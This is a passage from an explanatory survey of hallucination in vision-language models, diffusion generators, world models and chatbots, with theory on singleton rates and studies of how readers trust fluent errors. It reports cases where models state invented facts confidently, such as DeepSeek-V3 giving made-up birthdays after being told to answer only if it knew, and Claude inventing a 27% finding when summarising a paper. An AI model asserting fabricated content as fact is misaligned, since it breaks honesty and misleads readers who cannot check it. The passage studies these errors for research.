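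It is also uncertain how much harm the older fix, contrastive decoding, does. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a slight gain for LLaVA-1.5, with an adversarial score of 79.8% without the fix and 80.3% with it. Si and colleagues report nearly the same score with the fix, but their score without it is almost four points higher. They always took the most probable token. A weighted random draw would probably lower the score without the fix, which might explain the difference.

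### Where in a caption the errors fall

When a model writes a caption, it has to choose which objects to mention, whereas a yes-or-no question names the object for it. Each choice then becomes context for the next. To find where hallucinations occur in captions, Zhang, Bai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 random photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They split the captions into phrases at punctuation marks and conjunctions, and measured how often the word at each position was hallucinated. The rate peaked at the start of each phrase and then fell.

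They suggest that a new phrase is risky because the model must choose something new to describe and connect it to the picture, whereas later words follow from that choice. Grammar may account for part of the peak, because the protocol they followed looks for the names of absent objects, and the object comes early in a phrase such as "a fork on the left".

Errors also became more common as captions went on, though slowly. With $C_i$ as the hallucination rate in phrase $i$ of $N$, the average growth per phrase is

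$$R=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(C_{i+1}-C_i)=\frac{C_N-C_1}{N-1}$$

The middle terms cancel, so the figure depends only on the first and last phrases. It was 0.35 percentage points for LLaVA, or about three points over a ten-phrase caption. With the correction method that Zhang, Bai and colleagues propose, it was 0.07 points, a fivefold reduction, although they describe it as roughly sevenfold.

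The method tries up to five different first tokens for a phrase, and a small scoring network rates how well each phrase fits the picture. If none scores well enough, the method adds contrastive decoding. On AMBER, another set of captioning tests, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.8% to 3.9%. When the correction began at a random point in the first half of the phrase, the share fell only to 6.1%. The smaller drop supports correcting early, but it would also be expected if the false noun had often appeared before the correction began.

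LLaVA itself provided the training data for the scoring network by judging whether phrases matched their pictures. Its judgements agreed with AMBER's evaluation tool on 87% of 3,407 samples. So a model can often recognise a false phrase when asked about it separately, even if it would generate such a phrase in a caption. Simhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in text models, which can make errors despite having the relevant knowledge.

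Captions with fewer invented objects sometimes also left out more real ones. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 51.0% to 48.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 55.8% to 45.3% for its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, but rose slightly for the other two models tested. The trade-off is not fixed, since OpenAI's GPT-4V, a larger model from 2023, had a lower rate of invented objects (4.6%) than the unaltered LLaVA-1.5 and also mentioned more of the real ones (67.1%). All these models are several generations old, so the figures are better evidence about the mechanism than about how often current models invent objects.

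### A gap between two clusters

Extra fingers need a different explanation, because an unprompted diffusion model has no sentence to complete. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that such a model can generate samples between two clusters of training examples, called modes, where there were no training examples.

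The idea is easiest to see with single numbers instead of pictures. Suppose every training example is either 1 or 2, and both are equally common. The model starts from noise and repeatedly estimates which clean number a noisy value $x$ came from. Late in the process, if the remaining noise has standard deviation $\tau$, the best possible estimate is

$$\hat{x}_0(x)=1+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1.5)/\tau^2}}$$

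When $\tau$ is 0.5, this curve rises gently, and values of 1.49 and 1.51 give estimates of 1.49 and 1.51. When $\tau$ is 0.05, the same values give estimates of 1.02 and 1.98. As the noise approaches zero, the curve approaches a step at 1.5.

Neural networks learn smooth curves more easily than sudden jumps. Suppose the network learns a ramp that climbs from 1 at $x=1.4$ to 2 at $x=1.6$. A sample at 1.52 should move to 2, but the network's estimate is 1.6. If few sampling steps remain, the sample may end up between 1 and 2, at a value that never occurred in training.

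Researchers usually describe this in terms of the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which gives the direction in which a noisy value becomes more probable. The network's noise estimate is the score multiplied by a known factor. The true score changes abruptly between two clusters, but the network learns a version that is too smooth.

Aithal and colleagues tested the idea on narrow clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3. They trained a model on 50,000 examples and drew 100 million samples, some of which fell in the gaps. Fewer fell there when they used more training examples, and far fewer fell between the second and third clusters when they moved the third to 4. The strongest evidence that the network's learned score was responsible is that no samples fell in the gaps when they replaced it with the true score, which is known for such simple data.

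The next test used pictures with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated ones did. Averaging two pictures pixel by pixel would give faint, overlapping shapes, so the interpolation had to happen elsewhere. In a map of the network's internal representations, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom.

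They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and it generated hands with missing or extra fingers. By analogy with the squares, a hand halfway between two poses might show one finger in both positions. But they did not demonstrate this for hands, and they call mode interpolation a potential hypothesis about large generators.

The experiment used no prompt and no training pictures of six-fingered hands, so neither can explain the extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues also use an unusual reference for hallucination. They count a sample as a hallucination if it has practically no chance of occurring in the data the model was trained to imitate. A picture of a six-fingered hand can meet this definition even though it may not be false about the world, since some people do have six fingers on a hand.

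Hallucinated samples could often be detected while the model was generating them. The estimate $\hat{x}_0$ settles near the end for a normal sample but keeps changing for a hallucinated one. A filter based on that variation removed 95% of the hallucinated numbers and kept 98% of the valid ones. For hands, it removed 80% and kept 81%.

### Smoothness, added noise and finger counts

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the smoothness explanation by varying how smooth the learned score was. On clusters of numbers, they made the score smoother by penalising large weights or by using less training data, and both changes put more samples in the gaps between clusters. They then added a penalty for too smooth a score, and in one test faulty hands fell from 11.0% to 5.0%.

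The size of the effect varies a good deal. In another of their tests, the same type of model started at 23.3% and fell to 5.2%. Latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture as many large generators do, improved less, from 19.7% to 16.5% without text prompts. Their theoretical result is also weaker than their reading of it. They prove that a model's probability at a distance $\delta$ from the data is at least

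$$C\,e^{-S\delta-\frac{L}{2}\delta^2}$$

where $C$ is the lowest probability density at the edge of the data, $S$ limits the size of the score and $L$ limits how fast it changes. A sharper score has a larger $L$, which lowers this minimum. But a lower minimum does not guarantee that the probability itself is lower.

Sharpening can also reduce variety. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) sharpens the score between clusters, and *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) steers samples towards particular classes as they form. The latter notes that some interpolations are desirable, such as a new combination of attributes that a user wants. Bhosale and colleagues object that dynamic guidance covers too little of the real data. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, its recall (the share of real variety that the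 generated pictures cover) was 0.23, compared with 0.51 for their best model. Its precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) was higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.68.

A second explanation concerns the procedure that turns noise into a picture. The original procedure, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM, a popular faster one, does not. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) prove that DDIM can leave a sample stuck near the midpoint between two clusters even when the score is exact. In the example with 1 and 2, the best estimate at exactly 1.5 is also 1.5, so nothing moves the sample. Close to the midpoint, the push is too weak to carry the sample to a cluster in the time left. The fresh noise in DDPM can move it away from the midpoint.

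This adds to the smoothness account without replacing it. Ashiq and colleagues note that the two procedures yield the same distribution under mild conditions when the score is exact and the steps are infinitely fine. Sampling with exact scores can therefore strand only a tiny share of samples, and the large difference in their experiments came from a trained network. They showed that skipping steps did not cause the difference, because DDIM remained worse however many steps it took. Adding a few noisy steps at the end reduced DDIM's errors.

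Finger counts agree with them about the noise. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, trained a model on 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands and built a separate program to count the fingers in its output. (They remark that GPT-4o, a leading vision-language model of 2024, struggled to count the fingers on a clearly visible hand.) Another program first set aside hands too deformed to count. The last column below divides the miscounts by the number of hands that remained:

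| Procedure | Steps | Too deformed to count | Wrong number of fingers | Wrong number, among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 25 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| DDIM | 50 | 12.5% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| DDIM | 100 | 10.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| DDPM | 1,000 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that extra DDIM steps increase finger miscounts. Much of the increase occurs because, with more steps, fewer hands are filtered out as too deformed to count, so more can be counted as wrong. Among countable hands, the miscount rate barely changes. Even DDPM draws the wrong number of fingers on about one in nine countable hands.

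Teaching the model about structure helped more. When it was trained to generate each hand together with an outline of its shape, miscounts in one setting fell from 16.0% to 9.7% of all images, but the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality, got worse. Fu and colleagues found similar effects of step count and procedure in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large generator from 2024. The percentages, however, come from models trained on a few thousand hands and are weak evidence about current commercial generators.

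### Which stage fails in a world model

Generative world models make it easier to locate an error, because each stage can be tested separately. Such a model predicts the next frames of a game or a robot simulation from the player's or robot's actions. An encoder compresses each frame, a dynamics network predicts the next compressed frame from the action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a picture. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and held back ten more.

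Hansen and Wang describe three failures. In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder together distort the scene before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. In the second failure, the dynamics network predicts a plausible future that ignores the action. To detect this, they shuffle the actions between examples and check whether the prediction error rises. The third, scene divergence, appears over many predicted frames, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

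Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures come from situations that are rare in the training data. They tested this by sampling the tasks equally, so that those with long recordings no longer dominated. Using equal sampling only for the encoder and decoder improved the reconstruction of frames by 0.46 decibels but hardly changed the model's sensitivity to actions. When they used it only for the dynamics network, the model became more sensitive to actions and reconstruction did not change. Both changes improved longer predictions. This is good evidence that the first two failures arise in different parts of the model, even if they share a cause in the data.

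Their three warning signals are less specific. Hansen and Wang designed each for a different failure, but all three correlate about equally well (about 0.8) with the overall error of longer predictions. The signals can warn that a prediction is going wrong, but they don't show which stage is responsible.

On the ten unfamiliar tasks, the encoder and decoder were the bottleneck. The model's predictions were 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics network on 50 recordings of random actions per task, the predictions were still 11.3 decibels worse. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well made the predictions 2.7 decibels better than the repeated frame, and recordings of people playing raised the margin to 3.9 decibels. The missing information was therefore quite easy to collect, at least in simulation.

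## World level: birthdays that no pattern predicts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The paper, an earlier version of the 2026 one on accuracy tests, criticises tests that reward guessing and proves that pretraining tends to produce errors like these even if the training text contains no mistakes.

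A faulty "known answer" signal, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, might explain why a model gives a date instead of declining, but not why it lacks the date.

### Regular facts and arbitrary ones

Birthdays follow almost no pattern, so someone who had memorised a thousand of them would be no better at guessing the next one. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. English spelling, by contrast, has regularities that appear on every page of training text, so a network can spell words it has rarely met.

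Arbitrary facts cause little trouble if the training text repeats them. Nothing about France implies that its capital is Paris, but so many documents mention capitals that models rarely get them wrong. A person's birthday may appear only once in the training text, in a newspaper obituary, or not appear there.

Unlike birthdays, letter counts follow a rule, so a wrong count isn't caused by a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The network receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D, so DeepSeek-V3's mistake was a model-level error.

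### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The facts that appear exactly once in a training text can be used to estimate how much the text lacks, even though nobody can list the missing facts. Alan Turing devised the method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the training text contains $N$ birthday statements, each drawn independently from the same large source. Kalai and colleagues define the missing mass as the probability that a new draw is not in the sample, which here means that it is about a person whose birthday is not in the text. We can estimate it by removing one of the $N$ statements and checking whether the same person appears among the rest. If not, the removed statement would have been new. This happens only for people who appear once, so the singleton rate, which is the share of statements about such people, estimates the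 missing mass.

In symbols, let $p_i$ be the probability that a statement concerns person $i$, and $n_1$ the number of people who appear exactly once. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{n_1}{N}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}\;\approx\;\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}=\mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}]$$

The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$, which is close to 1 for anyone the text mentions rarely.

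Suppose a text contains 1,000 birthday statements, 200 of them about people who appear only once. The other 800 might be about 100 celebrities, with eight statements each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays the text does not give.

The rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the text covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 five times, it would contain 4,200 statements, and the rate would be only 4.8%.

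### From judging statements to generating them

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid error by not writing about the subject. To show that a pretrained model will not do this, Kalai and colleagues relate generating text to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The language model serves as the judge. Half of the statements in its test come from the training source and are all true, and the other half are random errors from $\mathcal{E}$. The model accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and otherwise rejects it.

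The judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to accept an error, which happens only when the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

If the judge rejects true statements, the argument depends on the model being calibrated. In this proof, calibration means only that the model's output falls below the threshold about as often as text from the training source does. Suppose 20% of the source text falls below it. Only half of the test comes from the source, so these statements make up 10% of the test, and the judge gets them all wrong. A calibrated model must then generate statements below the threshold about 20% of the time. Hardly any of these can be true, since there are few true statements and each one below the threshold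 has a tiny probability. So the error rate in the output is again about twice the judge's error rate on the test.

Together, the two cases give

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong, and $\delta$ measures the miscalibration.

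In the birthday example, about 20% of the true statements in the test, or 10% of the whole test, are about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model has no basis for telling true dates from false ones for these people. If it rejects all their dates, it gets that 10% wrong. If it accepts them all, it gets the false ones wrong, and those make up at least as much of the test. Either way it misjudges at least about 10% of the test, so it should generate false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

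### How much the bound guarantees

With an allowance for chance, the result for birthdays is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

with at least 99% probability. The 2 stands for the two valid answers to a question about a birthday, the right date and "I don't know", and the 364 for the wrong dates. The third term is very large for small samples. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives:

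| Birthday statements | Seen once | Allowance for chance | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 242% | none |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

With 1,000 statements, then, 20% is a reasonable estimate but not a guarantee. The argument also depends on these assumptions:

- The training statements are independent draws from one source, and the questions concern the same mix of people.
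- Every training statement is true, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- Each birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates and has no connection with anything else in the text.
- "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. It may appear in the training text, but does not count towards the singleton rate.
- The model is calibrated in the sense above, and has had no later training that changes this.
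- The model answers from its weights, without looking anything up.

Some of these assumptions make the result conservative. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways. The assumption of independence is more doubtful. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the Good-Turing estimate on real text, found it inaccurate, and suggested that the cause was the "clumpy" way words recur. Birthdays probably recur in clumps too. If three websites copy the same obituary, the birthday in it no longer counts as a singleton, even though the text covers no more people than before.

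The bound is also consistent with the model having memorised all 200 once-seen birthdays. It uses them to estimate how many other people are missing from the training data, and the model has to guess those people's birthdays.

Of the bound's assumptions, calibration is the one that later training can change. Pretraining tends to produce calibration because it adjusts the model to predict better. If the model gave too much probability to all the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down together would improve its predictions. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would make no errors but would be badly calibrated, because about 20% of the source consists of dates for such people and the model would never generate one. Its $\delta$ would be about 20%, which reduces the bound to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply the result only to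 base models.

For a calibrated model, the bound is close to the best possible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved the first version of the theorem, describes a crude program that repeats memorised facts and invents others at random. The program is well calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate.

### Tests with films, biographies and new materials

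Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between once-seen facts and false output. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. By changing how often facts recurred among 10,000 statements, they varied the share of once-seen facts from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

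At the top of that range, the models were wrong only half as often as the singleton rate alone would suggest. This is compatible with the theorem because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But with so much subtracted, the bound predicts little about the actual error rate. Miao and Kearns use the theorem as a guide to whether the error rate should rise or fall, and report that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

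They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in training. To test the effect of calibration, they took a training set with a once-seen share of 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In the smaller T5, miscalibration rose and hallucinations fell by about 40%. In both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration therefore does not reliably reduce hallucinations. Its effect presumably depends on whether the extra confidence goes to true statements.

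Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model generates statements outside its training text. They prove that if true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not change this as long as the model still innovates. A model that only repeats an error-free text avoids hallucination, but it does little more than a search engine does.

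The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays better than chemistry, where known compounds give clues to unknown ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace it with a set of promising candidates, each with a moderate chance of being true. If the candidates that a model proposes are true with average probability $\gamma$, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them is

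$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is one half, the model makes one discovery per hallucination. For a birthday that the training text doesn't contain, $\gamma$ is 1/365, so the model makes one lucky guess for every 364 errors.

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once, and counted a discovery when the model named exactly the right material from a set it had not seen. Discoveries rose steadily with the once-seen share in both models. False proposals also rose with that share in a further test of gpt-oss-20b, which used unseen materials from the same version of the database as its training examples. When they trained the model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration worsened as the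 once-seen share grew, and the link between that share and discoveries disappeared.

Both sets of experiments support the idea that a model trained on many once-seen facts produces content outside its training text more often. They are weaker evidence about what causes the errors. When Miao and Kearns made facts recur less often, they also increased the number of different facts. In one experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues held variety fixed, with 5,000 combinations of elements in every set of 10,000 examples, but they measured discoveries, not false proposals. Their "once-seen" items were also combinations of elements, each of which can include several materials, so they only roughly match the single facts in the theorem.

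### An argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion without statistics. They treat a language model as a computer program that returns an answer to every question. They represent the truth as a function $f$ that assigns one correct answer to each question, and they say a model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from $f$'s.

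Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number the models and the questions, and then build $f$ so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on. With numerical answers, the start might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
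|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 0 | **3** |
| Correct answer under $f$ | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to the nth question differs from the answers of the first n models, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More data or a larger network cannot prevent this, because the list already includes each model at every stage of its training.

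The argument is weak when applied to the real world. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. But they construct $f$ specifically to defeat the models, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary facts behave like it. A table of names and birthdays is finite, and a simple database can hold it. The concrete tasks they list as prone to hallucination are heavy computations, such as writing out all $2^n$ strings of length $n$ over a two-letter alphabet.

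### Declining to answer, and making errors rare

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, even that response can count as a hallucination, because it differs from the one correct answer. But it is not a falsehood, so by the usual definition the program never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim for the same reason.

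Xu and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as databases. They still maintain that a model that answers any question beyond its training data will be wrong in some formal world. That is true, but that formal world need not resemble the actual one.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. Infinitely many questions can together have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives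 a wrong answer less than once per million questions asked.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes. Their proof uses a program that memorises the training questions and answers and returns a blank for anything else. This requires an enormous amount of data, because the text must cover nearly every question short enough to be likely. An alphabet of 27 characters allows more than $10^{57}$ strings of 40 characters. They acknowledge that the amount can be huge and offer the result only as a rebuttal, since real language has patterns that reduce the need for data.

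Their result does not conflict with the one about birthdays. They set Kalai and Vempala's theorem aside as concerning training data that differ from the real world, but that theorem also assumes that both come from the same source. The errors it describes arise because the sample is finite. As the sample grows to cover everything people ask about, the singleton rate and the bound both fall towards zero. This has effectively happened already for capitals, but most people's birthdays will never appear in any public text.

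### Changed facts, unknown facts and unfamiliar objects

A model can be wrong about a fact it saw many times in training if the fact later changes. Suppose a thousand documents name a country's prime minister, and an election replaces that person the week after training ends. The singleton rate for this fact is zero, but the model's answer is wrong, and the repetition has probably made it more confident. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the questions and the training text come from the same source.

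The model might still recognise that a question is too recent, as Qwen3-1.7B sometimes did in Kazei's tests, usually when the question included a year. "Who is the prime minister?" gives no such clue. Some recent facts can also be predicted. The materials in Uzunoglu and colleagues' main test first appeared in the database after both models' knowledge ended, but the models found some of them because chemistry has patterns. An election result is harder to predict because it depends on much that no earlier text contains.

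Some facts appear in no record that a model could learn from. Kalai and colleagues give the example of unlisted birthdays, which people know but have not published. Perhaps nobody knows how many people crossed the Tarnbeck bridge on its opening day. An encrypted message has a definite meaning, but decrypting it without the key may take more computation than anyone has. "I don't know" is a correct answer in all these cases, but sometimes a model can learn a better one. If asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a famous statement about infinite sets) is true, it can reply that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it, as Suzuki and colleagues point out.

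Image generators have a similar problem with objects that are new or rarely photographed. If no training picture shows the Tarnbeck bridge, a generator can still draw a river, two banks and a plausible span, because bridges have much in common. But it has to invent the number of arches and the pattern of the railings, which are as arbitrary as a birthday. The basic diffusion procedure always produces a picture, so the generator has no equivalent of "I don't know".

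The birthday theorem does not transfer easily to image generators. Kalai and colleagues note that tokens can represent images as well as words, so the proof could in principle cover some of these models. But the proof requires a clear line between valid outputs and errors, and a picture can resemble a bridge more or less closely. The nearest experimental evidence is Hansen and Wang's work on world models, where the main obstacle seems to have been a shortage of examples rather than a lack of capacity.

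### What changes when a model can search

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers no longer depends on what its training text contained. If a fact is on a public page, search can remove the world-level cause, even if the page is new or is the only one that states the fact. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

If the answer is still wrong, the cause is usually the input or the model. The search may return a page about another person with the same name, or an old page that names the previous prime minister, and the error then comes from the input. If the right page is in the prompt and the model still gives a different date, the error comes from the model. Similarly, if an image generator accepts a photograph of the bridge, the arches become part of the input, and a model that draws the wrong number has failed to follow that input.

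Whether a missing fact is a world-level cause depends on what the system can consult. A base model has only its training text, while a chatbot with search can also use whatever the search engine finds. An unlisted birthday is in neither source. When the search finds nothing, the model can report that or give a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test scoring only accuracy still rewards giving a date.

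## Observer level: fluent errors that readers accept

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, Kalai could see the mistake at once, but most other readers could not have. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude summarised a paper Illingworth had co-written and said it proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is about poetry workshops with two community groups and contains no memory test or 27% figure. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was the author's own, and remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

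The observer level covers two claims. Observers decide which outputs count as hallucinations by writing definitions and labelling examples, and they overlook errors, including ones they would readily admit if someone pointed them out. Neither the labelling nor the oversight causes the model's errors. A stricter labelling rule raises the number of errors counted in a set of captions without changing the captions, and the 27% was in the summary before Illingworth read it.

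### Tone, trust and the decision to check

A reader may miss an error because they don't know the subject, or because they trust text that reads well. To tell these two causes apart, an experimenter needs readers who know the subject. For example, the experimenter could recruit people who have passed a quiz on a well-known novel and have them read chatbot conversations about it that vary in fluency and in whether they contain errors.

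Experiments should vary both how fluent an answer is and whether it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers believe 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones when a chatbot writes clumsily, and 95% and 55% when it writes well. Fluency makes them believe more falsehoods, but the gap between true and false answers is still 40 points, so they have become more trusting without becoming much worse at telling the two apart. An experiment that used only false answers would show the rise from 40% to 55% but not the equal rise for true answers.

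In an experiment described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational, even for far-fetched claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack a human touch. McVerry reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

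The experiment also compared ways of prompting people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click one if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button is the better test because everyone who saw it had to click.

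In *The Decision to Verify*, a study of chatbots used for information search, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that some users always checked the answers and others never did, although all had access to fact-checking tools. A warm tone made users agree more often with incorrect answers. Users who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be partly because careful people consult more sources.

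In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report that politeness made people less susceptible to hallucinations in an experiment built around a difficult quiz. This may be compatible with the results for warm or chatty chatbots, since a chatbot can be polite without being either. But it counts against any general rule that friendlier wording makes people more gullible.

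### Looking for errors and not finding them

The participants in the health experiment had no particular reason to look for mistakes, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked theirs to do so in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They showed 29 university students a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which a medic heals victims and an engineer clears rubble. The students predicted what one of these computer-controlled agents would do next, read an explanation of its behaviour, marked anything false or illogical in the explanation, and predicted again.

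A human expert wrote some of the explanations, a fixed template produced others, and a language model generated the rest. For each of its explanations, the model received either a short list of rules extracted from the agent's behaviour or raw records of situations and actions.

The students' marks had no statistically significant relationship with the hallucinations that were really there. The odds that a student perceived a hallucination were 1.62 times as high when the explanation contained one, and a ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. Their data are too few for so firm a conclusion. The logarithm of the odds ratio was 0.482 with a standard error of 0.942, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of

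$$e^{0.482\,\pm\,1.96\times 0.942}\;\approx\;0.26 \text{ to } 10.3$$

At the lower end of the range, students would have marked sound explanations more often than faulty ones, and at the upper end they would have been quite good at finding errors. The study therefore did not establish whether students could detect hallucinations.

In a firmer result from the same paper, the odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high after a rule-based explanation as after one based on raw records. Yet when the students compared such explanations side by side, they showed no significant preference for the rule-based ones. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation based on raw records did not fit the agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could have been right about an agent that behaved differently. A warning icon or a fact-checking button would do little for these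 students, because they had already noticed the problem and accepted the explanation anyway.

### What annotators are told to mark

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) includes the full written rules that its annotators followed to label errors. Its benchmark, SHEEP, contains 18,400 answers that five vision-language models gave to questions about photographs. It also contains 1,600 answers with deliberate mistakes, which people either wrote in imitation of the models or translated from answers written that way. Three annotators checked nearly every item and marked the words that were wrong.

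The rules define a hallucination as text that is inaccurate, or more specific than it should be, given the picture. These are some of their examples:

| Statement | What the picture shows | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| This is a beach in Thailand | A generic tropical beach | Mark as a hallucination |
| This is a street in Paris | The Eiffel Tower in the background | Do not mark |
| The man is a teacher | No clear sign of his job | Mark "teacher" |
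| The man is a teacher | He stands in front of a class of students | Do not mark |
| This restaurant serves Mexican food | No recognisable food or other sign of the cuisine | Mark "Mexican" |
| He looks sad because he lost his job | A termination notice and a box of office belongings | Do not mark |

The beach may really be in Thailand, but the rule concerns faithfulness to the picture, not factual accuracy.

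The rule about Paris, however, relies on knowledge from outside the picture. Someone who had never seen the Eiffel Tower would have no grounds for the inference, and someone who knew of the replica in Las Vegas might want more evidence. Mickus and colleagues recognise that an annotator's background may affect which statements they can infer. To address this, they refer annotators back to the definition, which gives no standard for how much background to assume.

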